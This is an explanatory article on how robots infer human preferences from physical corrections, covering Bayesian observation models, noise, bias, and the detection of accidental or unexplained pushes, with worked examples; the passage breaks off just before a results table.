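# Noise and dependence in sequences of physical corrections to robots

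## How does a push on a robot become evidence about what a person wants?

Robots work within arm's reach of people in manufacturing, rehabilitation and surgery, and researchers are testing them on household chores. When a person deliberately pushes, pulls or twists a moving robot to change what it is doing, the force they apply is a physical correction, or a push for short. Researchers study what a robot should infer about the person's preferences from a push, and how confident it should be after one push or several.

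The usual example comes from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), which first set out the approach. A robot arm carries a coffee mug high in the air from a cabinet to a table. The mug would break if it slipped from that height, so the person sitting nearby pushes the arm down.

Most robots that are safe to touch use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring attached to its planned path. The arm yields when pushed and returns to the path when released. Here, the mug would go back up, and the person would have to keep pushing until the task was over. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), a plain-language account by the same researchers, opens with the example of a friend who is about to spill a drink. Grabbing the friend's hand stops the spill, but a robot stopped in the same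 way would resume spilling when released.

A robot under impedance control treats a push as a disturbance, absorbing it safely and then carrying on. Bajcsy and colleagues argue that this discards information. The robot's plan was the best one available for its programmed objective, so the person would have had no reason to intervene if that objective had been right. The push is therefore evidence that the objective is wrong, and its direction is evidence about the right one.

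In a halfway approach, described by Losey and O'Malley (2017) in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a push bends a stretch of the robot's future path, after which the arm rejoins its original route. The person no longer has to hold the arm in place the whole time, but the robot learns nothing about why the person pushed. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compares this approach with learning from pushes, using simulations in which a person steers a cup away from a laptop. After four corrections, the robot that learned the person's preference followed the preferred path unaided, while a robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person. A learned preference also applies in places the person never touched, so if someone has pushed the arm closer to one table, it will move closer to a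 second table too.

### Features and reward weights

Before a robot can learn a preference, its designers have to decide how to represent a preference as numbers. They begin with a list of features, which are measurable aspects of a motion, such as the mug's height above the table, its tilt or its distance from the person. Each feature has a value at every moment, and adding up each feature's values over the whole motion gives the feature count Φ, which has one entry per feature.

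The person's preferences then become a list of reward weights, written θ, one for each feature. A large positive weight means the person wants a lot of that feature, a negative weight means they want little of it, and zero means they don't care. The reward of a motion is the weighted sum

reward = θ · Φ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Suppose the height feature runs from 0 at the table to 1 at the top of the cabinet, and the robot records it at ten moments. A motion that stays at 0.8 has a height count of 8, and one that stays at 0.3 has a count of 3. If a person's weight on height is −1, these motions score −8 and −3, so the lower one is better for that person by five points. If the weight is 0, height doesn't affect which motion is better.

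The robot can compute Φ for any path it considers, but it has to estimate θ. It plans by searching for the path with the highest reward under its current estimate, so a wrong estimate produces a wrong path however well the motors work. In the simulations of Losey and colleagues, the robot initially gives weight only to the length of the path, so it heads straight for the goal.

All of this assumes that the list of features is the right one, as Bajcsy and colleagues state. Researchers still use the linear form despite this assumption. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a robot arm and for a simulated car, where the features include the distance to traffic cones, the distance to puddles and the car's speed.

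### From a push to a whole motion

The reward formula scores entire motions, but a push is a force that lasts only a moment. Bajcsy and colleagues first relate the two directly through the reward the robot could still collect after the push if it behaved perfectly from then on. Computing this for every candidate θ takes too long when the arm is already moving.

As an intermediate step, the robot uses the push to construct an intended trajectory, which is an estimate of the motion the person wanted. The planned path can be treated as a series of points, and the push displaces the point where the arm is now. Moving only that point would leave the old path with a spike in it, which the person presumably did not want. The method therefore spreads the displacement along the path, so that neighbouring points move most of that distance, distant points hardly move, and the start and goal stay where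 they were.

In symbols, with ξ for the planned trajectory and ξ′ for the intended one,

ξ′ = ξ + μA⁻¹U

Here U lists the person's force at the moment of the push and zero at every other moment. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, and its inverse spreads the effect of the push along the path. The number μ sets how far a force of a given size bends the path.

The robot now has two whole motions to compare. If the bent path lowers the mug enough to reduce the height count from 8 to 6, the robot can describe the push as a two-unit reduction in the height feature.

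The intended trajectory is a guess, though, because the person never demonstrated it. Its shape depends on settings the designers picked. Bajcsy and colleagues used a matrix based on acceleration, and Losey and colleagues used one based on velocity. A corrected motion may also be only an acceptable recovery from where the robot was, not what the person would have chosen from the start, as Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, a study of 876 corrections from 120 people.

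Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit this construction into a wider scheme. They treat a push as an implicit choice among all the displacements the person could have applied, each of which stands for the bent path it would produce. Demonstrating a task and switching the robot off are also implicit choices, made from different sets of options. In every case the robot infers which weights would make the person's choice sensible.

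### One push and Bayes' rule

The robot does this with Bayes' rule, which has three ingredients. The prior is the set of probabilities that the robot assigns to different reward weights before the push. The observation model is a formula for how probable a given push is if the person has given weights. The posterior is the set of probabilities after the push. For a given plan,

P(θ | push) = P(push | θ) × P(θ) / P(push)

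The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all candidate values of θ, which makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. In the observation models used since 2017, the probability of a push increases with the reward of its intended trajectory minus a penalty for the person's effort.

Suppose the person either wants the mug low or doesn't care about its height. Losey and colleagues ran a simulation with two candidates of this kind and gave "low" a prior probability of 0.1, so the robot began fairly sure that height was irrelevant. Now suppose the person pushes down, and the observation model gives that push a probability of 0.6 if they want the mug low and 0.1 if they don't care. These last two numbers are invented for illustration.

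- Low: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- Don't care: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

The total is 0.15, so the posterior probability of "low" is 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4. One push has raised it from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, but "don't care" is still slightly more probable.

The final probability depends heavily on the starting one. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, work through a similar problem, whether to hold a cup horizontally or vertically, and start with equal probabilities. From there, the downward push above would have raised "low" to about 86 per cent. The push provides the same evidence in both cases because it is six times as probable under one candidate as under the other, so it multiplies the odds by six.

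The robot learns only from that ratio. If a push were equally probable whatever the person wanted, the ratio would be one and the posterior would equal the prior. Losey and colleagues observe that treating pushes as random disturbances amounts to choosing this observation model. The older approach is therefore the special case of the newer one where pushes provide no evidence about what the person wants.

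### Several pushes

People often push more than once. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, write the general problem for a sequence of k pushes, which produce intended trajectories ξ′₁ to ξ′ₖ. Bayes' rule stays as it was, except that the observation model must now supply the probability of the entire sequence, starting from the robot's initial plan ξ₀:

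P(ξ′₁, ξ′₂, …, ξ′ₖ | ξ₀, θ)

This quantity is much harder to write down, because the probability of the second push could depend on what the first one did, the probability of the third could depend on both, and the person might already be planning the third push when they make the first.

Most of the early work replaces it with a product:

P(ξ′₁ | ξ₁, θ) × P(ξ′₂ | ξ₂, θ) × … × P(ξ′ₖ | ξₖ, θ)

where ξ₁ is the robot's plan at the time of the first push, ξ₂ its plan at the time of the second, and so on. The step from the joint probability to the product is the assumption of conditional independence: for given reward weights and a given current plan, one push carries no information about another.

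The pushes are assumed to be conditionally independent, which means that earlier pushes wouldn't help predict the next one for anyone who already knew the person's preference and the robot's current plan. Without that knowledge, they can help. Someone who wants the mug low will push down repeatedly, so a bystander who saw the first push could predict the second. Jeon and colleagues use the same kind of product, under the same condition, for mixtures of signals such as a demonstration followed by corrections.

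In the mug example, the product means that the posterior after one push serves as the prior for the next. If the person pushes down again, and the two probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.1, "low" rises from 40 per cent to 80 per cent. A third push takes it to 96 per cent. (A real robot would replan between pushes, which would change the probabilities.)

The attraction of the assumption is speed. Losey and colleagues want an answer within milliseconds to seconds, while the person still has a hand on the arm, and a product lets the robot absorb each push as it arrives and then discard it. With some further approximations, and with a single best estimate of θ in place of a full set of probabilities, Bajcsy and colleagues get the whole update down to one line:

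new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ))

The constant α sets the size of the step. If α is 0.1 and the push lowers the height count by two, the weight on height falls by 0.2. The robot then replans the rest of the motion with the new weight.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested this rule with ten people, who corrected a robot arm in three tasks where it tilted a cup, carried it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. With the rule, participants used less force, spent less time pushing and got better task performance than with impedance control alone (p < 0.0001 on each measure), but they did not find the learning robot more predictable. The test was also easy, because all ten participants had technical backgrounds, the experimenters chose the target motion and showed it to them beforehand, and the robot had only one weight to learn in each task.

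### Imprecise, empty and connected pushes

Outside such conditions, three things complicate the inference: pushes are imprecise, some of them carry no message, and they depend on one another.

Physical corrections are imprecise partly because of the person's body and partly because of the robot. An arm with seven joints is awkward to steer by hand, and a person who means only to lower a mug may also tilt it. Even a well-aimed push changes several features at once. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) describe someone dragging an arm away from a laptop. This also changes the arm's distance from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and alters its posture, and the person may have wanted any of these changes.

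Other pushes don't reflect any preference that the robot can represent. Someone might bump the arm while reaching for a napkin, or push it because of something missing from the robot's list of features. These pushes should not change the weights, but an observation model built for deliberate corrections cannot exclude them, so it shifts the weights towards whichever features happened to change.

Dependence is clearest in an example from Li and colleagues. Two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries, and the person wants it kept clear of a hat on the table without being squashed or stretched. Correcting both arms at once is hard, so the person first moves one arm away from the hat, which brings the arms closer together and squeezes the bag. Taken alone, this push suggests that the person wants the bag squeezed, but they then adjust the other arm to relieve the squeeze.

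## How is an imprecise push modelled?

The mug example used made-up probabilities for a downward push. A working robot needs an observation model, which gives the probability of any push under any reward weights. To build one, designers have to decide what people are trying to do when they push and what errors they make. Researchers have mostly used four models, and the choice has large effects, because the same gentle push can support a preference under one model and count against it under another.

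### Pushing for long-run value

Losey and colleagues begin by supposing that people choose a push for what it will lead to:

P(u | x, r, θ) = exp(Q(x, r + u; θ)) / ∫ exp(Q(x, r + ũ; θ)) dũ

The person's force is u. The arm's state, x, consists of the positions and speeds of its joints. The robot's command to its motors is r, so r + u is the combined effect on the arm. Q is the long-run value of that combination, which is the total reward minus a penalty for the person's effort if the robot behaves perfectly from the next moment on. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the given power. The denominator is the normaliser, which adds up the numerator over every force ũ the person could have applied, including none.

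Because the formula is exponential, the difference in value between two pushes sets the ratio of their probabilities. A push worth one point more than another is 2.7 times as probable, and one worth two points more is 7.4 times as probable. Good pushes are therefore common, slightly worse ones fairly common and terrible ones rare. Cognitive scientists use the same formula, called a Boltzmann distribution, to describe human choices.

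As it stands, the formula fixes how error-prone people are. Multiplying Q by a rationality coefficient β makes this adjustable, with a lower β representing a noisier person. At β = 0 every push is equally probable, so the person is acting at random. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best push.

Suppose the person can push the mug down, leave it alone or push it up, which would give height counts of 6, 8 and 10, and ignore effort for the moment. For someone whose weight on height is −1, these options are worth −6, −8 and −10. For someone who doesn't care, they are all worth 0, so each has a probability of one third whatever β is. With β = 1, the person who wants the mug low pushes down with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 0.87. A robot that started with equal probabilities would then give "low" about 72 per cent. Other values of β, and a push in the other direction, give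 these results:

| β | Probability of "low" after a push down | Probability of "low" after a push up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 72% | 5% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.002% |

A push down can never raise the probability of "low" above 75 per cent here, because someone who doesn't care would still push down a third of the time. A push up can bring that probability arbitrarily close to zero. If the person wants the mug low but their hand slips upwards, a robot that assumes β = 3 almost rules out the correct preference, while one that assumes β = 0.1 barely changes its estimate.

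Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. If a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward stays among the best explanations at any β. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't measure β to guess low.

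In the simulations, people's choices were demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops on small grid maps. Estimating β beforehand from choices made for a known reward worked nearly as well as knowing the true value, and much better than using the usual default of 1 when the choices were poor. The simulations didn't include physical pushes, but the proofs apply to any choice that follows the Boltzmann formula.

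A value of β means little unless the scale of the reward weights is known. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They fix the length of the weight vector θ at one so that values of β are comparable, and then estimate β from the pushes. Leaving β out of the formula, as many papers do, sets it to 1, so the size of the weights determines how reliable the person is assumed to be.

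### Choosing an intended trajectory

Because Q takes too long to compute during a push, the second model of Losey and colleagues applies the same exponential formula to whole motions:

P(ξ′ | ξ, θ) = exp(θ · Φ(ξ′) − λ‖ξ′ − ξ‖²) / ∫ exp(θ · Φ(ζ) − λ‖ζ − ξ‖²) dζ

As before, ξ is the robot's plan and ξ′ is the intended trajectory. The squared distance between them, ‖ξ′ − ξ‖², is a proxy for the person's effort, since a harder push bends the path further. The positive number λ is the weight on that effort, and ζ runs over every trajectory the person could have intended. An optional rationality coefficient multiplies the whole exponent in both places.

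The person in this model weighs reward against effort. Suppose effort is a quarter of the squared change in the height count. For someone whose weight on height is −1, lowering the count from 8 to 6 gains two points of reward for one point of effort. Going on to 4 would gain four points in total for four of effort, which is no better than doing nothing, so 6 is the best place to stop. Someone with a weight of −3 would go all the way to 2. A gentle push therefore suggests that the person doesn't want the mug lower very badly, though they may still want it lower than they pushed it.

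Moving from forces to trajectories also changes what the person expects of the robot. In the long-run value model, the person pushes as if the robot will understand at once and do everything right afterwards, whereas in the intended-trajectory model, they judge the push only by the bent path.

### Aiming at the best trajectory and missing

A person might instead know exactly which motion they want and be unable to steer the arm through it. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, express this as a target plus an error:

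Φ(ξ′) = Φ(ξ*(θ)) + n, with n ~ N(0, N)

ξ*(θ) is the trajectory with the highest reward under θ. The error n has one entry per feature and comes from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero. The covariance matrix N describes how large the errors in each feature tend to be and whether errors in different features are correlated.

This model has no penalty for effort, so a gentle push can only be an error or a sign of a mild preference. Suppose the best path for someone who wants the mug low has a height count of 3, the best path for someone who doesn't care is the robot's current plan, with a count of 8, and the error has a standard deviation of 2. A push that lowers the count to 6 misses the first target by 3 and the second by 2. That push is nearly twice as probable if the person doesn't care, so the probability that they want the mug low falls from 50 to 35 per cent, even though they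 pushed it down. A robot that considered a range of weights would infer a mild preference for a low mug.

That seems a poor description of someone who nudges an arm and waits to see what happens. Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that other targets are possible, and chose the best trajectory for consistency with earlier work. But the model does represent the noise explicitly. If the typical error were 4, the same push would be only 1.2 times as probable from someone who doesn't care, so a push from a less steady hand is weaker evidence. Gaussian errors also suit the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity and its uncertainty from noisy measurements. Losey and O'Malley build one on this model.

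### Merely improving on the plan

The least demanding model requires only that the person makes things better:

θ · Φ(ξ′) > θ · Φ(ξ)

The corrected motion has a higher reward than the plan but may still be far from the best. This idea comes from web search. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) consider a person who sees results A, B, C and D and clicks on B and D. The clicks suggest that a list beginning with B and D would have been better, but the person may never have seen the best list. Shivaswamy and Joachims call learning from such partial improvements coactive learning.

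The quality of the feedback is the share c of the possible improvement that the person delivers. For someone with a weight of −1 on height in the mug example, the plan scores −8 and the best path −3, so the possible improvement is five points. A correction that scores −6 gains two of them, so c is 0.4. The robot doesn't need the value of c, which appears only in the analysis.

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to two robots, PR2 and Baxter. In one version, the user takes hold of Baxter's arm, which then feels light, and moves one point of the planned path to a slightly better place, for instance so that a knife passes further from a flower. This is much easier than guiding every joint through an ideal motion.

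Taken literally, the inequality is unforgiving, because a single slip that makes things worse would rule out the true weights for good. People do slip. When Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the assumption on the search behaviour of 16 students, the rankings inferred from clicks were better than the originals for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. (In most of the remaining cases, the clicks implied no change.)

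A noise parameter softens the rule. Wang and Fitzgerald use

P(ξ′ preferred to ξ) = F((V(ξ′) − V(ξ)) / σ)

where V is the value of a motion to the person, σ is the amount of noise, and F(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the correction improves the value by 2 and σ is 2, the probability is 0.84. If σ is 20, it is 0.54, which is close to the 0.5 that applies to someone who doesn't care. The robot compares the correction with only one alternative, its own plan, so it doesn't need an integral over everything the person could have done.

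### A shortcut through the normaliser

The intended-trajectory model does need that integral, and a robot can't compute it while someone is holding its arm. Losey and colleagues use Laplace's method, which replaces a complicated curve with a bell curve fitted at one point, because the area under a bell curve has a simple formula. They fit it at the robot's own plan ξ, where the reward is θ · Φ(ξ) and the effort is zero. The normaliser then becomes roughly exp(θ · Φ(ξ)), which leaves

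P(ξ′ | ξ, θ) ≈ exp(θ · (Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)) − λ‖ξ′ − ξ‖²)

Only two trajectories remain in the formula, and the robot already has both.

The trouble is that the plan is the peak of the curve only for the weights the robot already believes in. For any other weights the peak is somewhere else, and a bell curve centred on the plan misses it. The size of the mistake is easy to see in the mug example. If the height count can take any value and effort costs a quarter of the squared change, the exact integral has a simple answer. The push from 8 to 6 then has the following probabilities, relative to its probability for someone who doesn't care:

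| Weight on height | Exact normaliser | Approximated normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 403 |

With the exact normaliser, a weight of −3 explains the push poorly, because a person with that weight would have pushed the mug down to 2. The approximation loses this information and makes the logarithm of the probability linear in θ, so the more extreme the weight, the better it appears to explain the push.

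The effort term in the formula also cancels in Bayes' rule, because it doesn't contain θ and so multiplies the probability of every candidate by the same number. In the exact model, effort does affect the result through the normaliser, which depends on how hard each kind of person would have pushed.

Other approximations avoid this problem but require more computation. Li and colleagues, who work with sequences of pushes, divide by the best score the person could have achieved under the same θ. For the single push above, this gives the exact figures in the middle column. However, the robot has to solve an optimisation problem for each candidate θ, so Li and colleagues solve these problems in advance for a sample of candidates. For full demonstrations, which a robot doesn't have to process in real time, Bobu and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over 1,500 sampled trajectories. They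 say this works well but has no theoretical justification.

With straight-line evidence, only the prior stops the weights from running away. Losey and colleagues use a bell curve centred on the old estimate, with variance α. The robot then looks for the θ that maximises

θ · (Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)) − ‖θ − old θ‖² / 2α

Setting the slope to zero gives the one-line rule that Bajcsy and colleagues had used in 2017:

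new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ))

In the derivation, the step size α is the variance of the prior. It measures how unsure the robot was about the weights before the push, not how steady the person's hand was. A careful push and a clumsy one therefore move the weights equally far if they change the features equally. The tenth push also counts as much as the first, because a log-likelihood that is linear in the weights shifts a Gaussian prior without narrowing it. Designers can choose a smaller α for a clumsy person, but it then applies to all of that person's pushes, including the careful ones.

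Shivaswamy and Joachims derived the same rule, with α equal to 1, by assuming only that people improve on the plan. They call it the Preference Perceptron. Losey and O'Malley's update has the same form, but with a matrix that depends on the noise in place of α. Because quite different assumptions about the person lead to this rule, its success in experiments is weak evidence about how people push. Abi Nader and colleagues still started from the same approximated formula in 2025, replacing α with a matrix of prior variances.

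Losey and colleagues tested their shortcuts in a simulation where the person chose pushes by long-run value. Normalised regret, a measure of lost reward, was 0.55 for a robot that kept a full set of probabilities and 0.62 for one that used the one-line rule. The difference is small, but the test favoured the rule because only one weight was unknown, the full method considered only two values for it, and the experimenters had set α so that both methods agreed after the first push. Nobody can tune α this way for a person whose preferences are unknown.

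### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose someone who wants the mug lower also accidentally shifts it sideways, changing its distance from their body. If the accidental changes are as often towards the body as away from it, the error has a mean of zero and largely averages out. If the person tends to pull the mug towards themselves, the error is biased, and further pushes make it worse.

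With a step size of 0.1, take accidental changes of typical size 0.5 in the distance feature. Over ten pushes, unrelated zero-mean errors shift the weight on distance by about 0.16, while a steady pull of 0.5 shifts it by 0.5. After a hundred pushes the figures are about 0.5 and 5. The intended change in height also grows with the number of pushes, so random errors become small beside it, but a steady pull keeps pace. (Errors that are random but shared between neighbouring pushes cancel more slowly than this calculation suggests.)

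None of the four models includes a tendency to pull in one direction. The Gaussian model excludes it by setting the mean error to zero, and Losey and O'Malley say that this may be wrong in practice. In the two exponential models, pushes of equal value are equally probable, so a harmless slip towards the body is as likely as one away from it. The improvement model allows any error that leaves the person better off, but the Preference Perceptron still learns from the accidental part of the push.

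The analysis by Shivaswamy and Joachims helps to identify which biases do lasting damage. They prove that after T corrections

average regret ≤ (ε₁ + … + ε_T) / cT + 2B‖θ‖ / c√T

Regret is the gap between the reward of the robot's choice and the best possible reward, B is the greatest possible length of the feature-count vector, and ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of the person's true weights. Each ε is the amount by which a correction falls short of its share c of the possible improvement. The second term shrinks as corrections accumulate. A version of the result for regret averaged over many possible histories requires only that the expected improvement be large enough, so occasional slips do no lasting harm. But if the person's corrections fall short on average at every step, the first term never shrinks and the guarantee is weak.

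A pull towards the body might not fall short in this sense. If the person doesn't mind how close the mug is, a push that lowers it is still an improvement, and later pushes can undo whatever the robot wrongly learned about distance, though this takes extra work.

Losey and colleagues measured that work in a simulation. A robot carries a cup across a two-dimensional world and must trade off the length of its path, the cup's height above the table and its distance from the person. The simulated person cares about height but not distance, with true weights of 0.5 and 0, and the robot starts with both weights at 0. Whenever the robot strays too far from the preferred path, the person corrects it. The corrections vary randomly around the ideal one, with a bias towards the person's body.

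One robot used the rule above and updated all its weights after every correction. The other updated only the weight of the feature that had changed most, on the assumption that people mean to change one thing at a time. The first robot needed correction at 5.24 timesteps on average, and the second at 3.56, about a third fewer. The robot that updated everything learned early that distance from the person mattered, and the person spent the second half of the task undoing this. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two robots behaved identically.

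The one-weight rule works here because the intended change is usually larger than the accidental one. If the accidental change were larger, the robot would learn only that change. The rule does not estimate or subtract the bias. In a later study by the same researchers with twelve participants, the rule led to better final weights overall only when two weights needed correcting.

A robot can also respond to bias by lowering β, which gives every choice less weight. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people whose reasoning was biased. Fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen next. Even where it helped, a correct model of the bias often did much better.

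Abi Nader and colleagues get the missing information from speech. If a driver turns the wheel and says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model picks out the features the driver mentioned. The robot then gives the weights of those features a large prior variance and the other weights a very small one, so an accidental change in the distance to a puddle hardly affects the learned weights. The method also uses the language model to suggest how far the weights of the mentioned features should move. In tests on a robot arm and in a driving simulator, combining speech with physical corrections reduced the error in the learned weights by more than 70 per cent compared with learning from physical corrections alone.

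## How can a robot recognise a push it should not learn from?

The one-line update rule learns from every push, including accidental bumps and deliberate pushes about a feature the robot lacks. Researchers have mostly treated these two cases as separate problems. An accidental bump may produce a distinctive force signal, such as a sudden spike, so engineers train classifiers to detect it. A deliberate push about a missing feature produces the same kind of signal as any other deliberate push, so the robot can detect it only by finding that its existing features explain the push poorly.

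### Accidental contact

Many robot arms measure a person's push only indirectly, through sensors in their joints. A model of the arm's mass and motion predicts what those sensors should read if nobody is touching the arm. The difference between the reading and the prediction is an estimate of the outside force.

Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, describe a way to tell intentional contact from accidental contact. They subtract the forces that the task itself should produce, such as the resistance of a table the robot is wiping, and attribute the rest to the person. Two recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from earlier measurements, then process the signal fifty times a second. One network detects whether anyone is touching the arm. If someone is, the other classifies the contact as intentional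 or accidental.

Both networks receive the strength of the signal without its direction, so they classify a contact by how the force rises and falls. The arm yields to contact labelled intentional, and after contact labelled accidental it backs away until the person is at a safe distance.

One person supplied all the training data, about fourteen and a half minutes for the first network and just over five for the second. Lippi and colleagues then tested both networks on that person and on four others:

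| Share of samples labelled correctly | Person who supplied the training data | Four new people |
|---|---|---|
| Contact or no contact | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| Intentional or accidental | 89.3% | 81.6% |

For learning, the most harmful error is mistaking an accidental contact for an intentional one, which happened with roughly three in ten accidental samples from the new people. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because each sample covers a fiftieth of a second and Lippi and colleagues attribute the errors to the start of a contact, when the networks have too little data. In one trial, the correct label for an intentional contact arrived in under a second. A robot could delay its weight update until the label settles, but the study did not test this, because its robot learned nothing from contact and resumed its task afterwards.

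Newer systems use similar signals. *Fast reprogramming and adaptive reproduction of contact-rich assembly* lists two cues from earlier work, how quickly the joint torque changes and which frequencies it contains. *Real-Time Classification of Intentional and Unintentional Physical Contacts* (2025), from Hanyang University's Human Robot Collaboration LAB, describes a set of decision trees that vote to classify each window of about 200 milliseconds as no contact, intended contact or collision. To stop the label flickering, the system waits for a second of calm before it leaves the collision state. The lab calls the results reliable but gives no accuracy figure. *ST-HMR* (2026) reports 94.75 per cent accuracy on an industrial arm without torque sensors, but only for detecting collisions, which is easier than judging what a person meant.

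Accuracy figures also depend on whether the recorded accidents were real or staged. Real accidents are rare and hard to record, so researchers stage them. In *LiHRA* (2025), a dataset for monitoring risk around robots, three of the six scenarios end in a collision, and the actor had instructions to behave as if the robot had hit them by accident. Someone who knows that a collision is coming may tense up or recoil differently from someone who doesn't, so a classifier trained on staged accidents could learn to recognise acted reactions instead of real ones.

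Some systems estimate intention from the energy of a push instead of labelling the push. In *MOMO*, Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center track how much energy a person puts into each direction of the arm's movement. The tracked energy decays over time, and the robot converts its level into an intention index between 0 and 1. The robot changes its planned motion only when the index passes a threshold, so a sustained push should change the plan but a light, brief knock should not. Visitors used the system at a trade fair in 2025, but Knauer and colleagues don't report how often it mistook one kind of contact for the other.

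There may also be cases where no classifier can succeed, because the two kinds of contact produce the same signal. Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, show this for a robot that must let go of an object only when the person has a firm grip. An accidental touch from below and a firm grasp can both register as an upward force. Their robot therefore moves the object slightly up and down, and meets resistance in both directions if the person is gripping it but in only one if they are just touching it. With 12 participants and 30 objects, 97.5 per cent of handovers succeeded, over 30 per cent better than two common methods that only wait and measure. The test wouldn't transfer directly to corrections, since a person who deliberately pushes a robot's arm with an open palm also resists in only one direction. But a robot that is unsure whether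 to learn from a push could in principle act to get more information.

Other recent work assumes that the person's contact is intentional. In *TATIC*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) trained a network on contacts lasting between half a second and two seconds. The network sorts each contact into one of five messages: guide the arm, keep a wider margin, slow down, stop, or switch to another target. It scores 0.904 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It has no category for accidental contact, so it classifies any bump long enough to register as an instruction.

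A label alone also omits the classifier's uncertainty. Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025) argue in their review, *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, that a robot's controller should receive calibrated uncertainty along with estimates of intent. If the estimates are calibrated, about 70 per cent of the contacts given a 70 per cent probability of being intentional are intentional. With calibrated estimates, the robot could make a smaller update after a doubtful contact, instead of learning from it fully or ignoring it.

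### Pushes about a missing feature

Suppose a robot is carrying a mug, and the only feature it has is the mug's height above the table. A person who wants the mug further from their body pushes the arm sideways, and the mug also dips a little. The robot can describe this push only as a change in height, so it learns to carry the mug lower.

But that would be an odd way to ask for a lower mug, because someone who wanted one could have pushed straight down with much less force. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) based a test on this observation in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. If an easier push would have changed the known features by the same amount, the person probably meant to correct something else, or possibly nothing at all.

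In principle, a robot can recognise such a push using Bayes' rule alone, if it keeps joint probabilities for the weights θ and the rationality coefficient β. When no weights make the push look sensible, a β near zero fits best, and the robot learns almost nothing from the push. Bobu and colleagues call β, used in this way, the robot's situational confidence. The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is holding the arm, so they split it into steps, assuming that people first choose the feature values they want and then a push that produces them.

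**The effort gap.** After a push u, the robot bends its path as usual and computes the new feature counts, Φ(ξ′). It then searches for u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same counts. The wasted effort is ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖².

**From the gap to β.** Every push that leads to the same feature counts has the same reward, so the weights drop out of the observation model and only effort remains. Laplace's method, fitted this time at the true peak u*, gives

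log P(u | Φ(ξ′), β) ≈ −βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

Here k is the number of components in the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints, and λ is the weight on effort. The first term favours a low β if the person wasted effort. The second favours a high β, because the pushes of a reliable person cluster tightly around the best one. The two balance at

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

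In a simplified example, a push has three components, λ = 1, and only the downward component affects height. A push of 5 units down and 1 sideways has a squared effort of 26. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 5 units straight down, with a squared effort of 25, so the gap is 1 and β̂ is 1.5. If the person instead pushes 1 unit down and 5 sideways, the squared effort is still 26, but 1 unit straight down would have had the same effect on height. The gap is then 25, and β̂ falls to 0.06.

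**Explained or unexplained.** A value of 0.06 doesn't mean much until the robot knows which values are normal. Bobu and colleagues collect pushes from people who have been told what to correct, so they know whether the feature is on the robot's list. They compute β̂ for every push and fit one distribution to the explained pushes and another to the unexplained ones. For a new push, the robot compares the heights of the two curves at β̂:

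p = P(β̂ | explained) / (P(β̂ | explained) + P(β̂ | unexplained))

The result p is the probability that the push is explained, if both kinds of push were equally likely beforehand. The choice of λ does not affect p, provided the calibration used the same value.

**A scaled update.** The old rule gains a factor w between 0 and 1:

new θ = old θ + αw(Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ))

w = p eᵃ / (p eᵃ + (1 − p)g)

In this formula a is new θ · (Φ(ξ′) − Φ(ξ)), which comes from the approximated observation model of the previous section. The number g is the probability density of the feature change if the push is unexplained. Such pushes scatter the features around the robot's plan in a bell curve, whatever the person's weights are. For one feature, g = √(ν/π) × exp(−ν × change²), where a larger ν means a narrower curve. Because w depends on the new weights, the robot has to solve for them numerically. (Bobu and colleagues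 use costs in place of rewards, which reverses the signs.)

For the push that lowers the mug's height count from 8 to 6, let the old weight be 0, α be 0.1 and ν be 0.125, which gives the bell curve a standard deviation of 2. Then g is 0.121, and the results for three values of p are:

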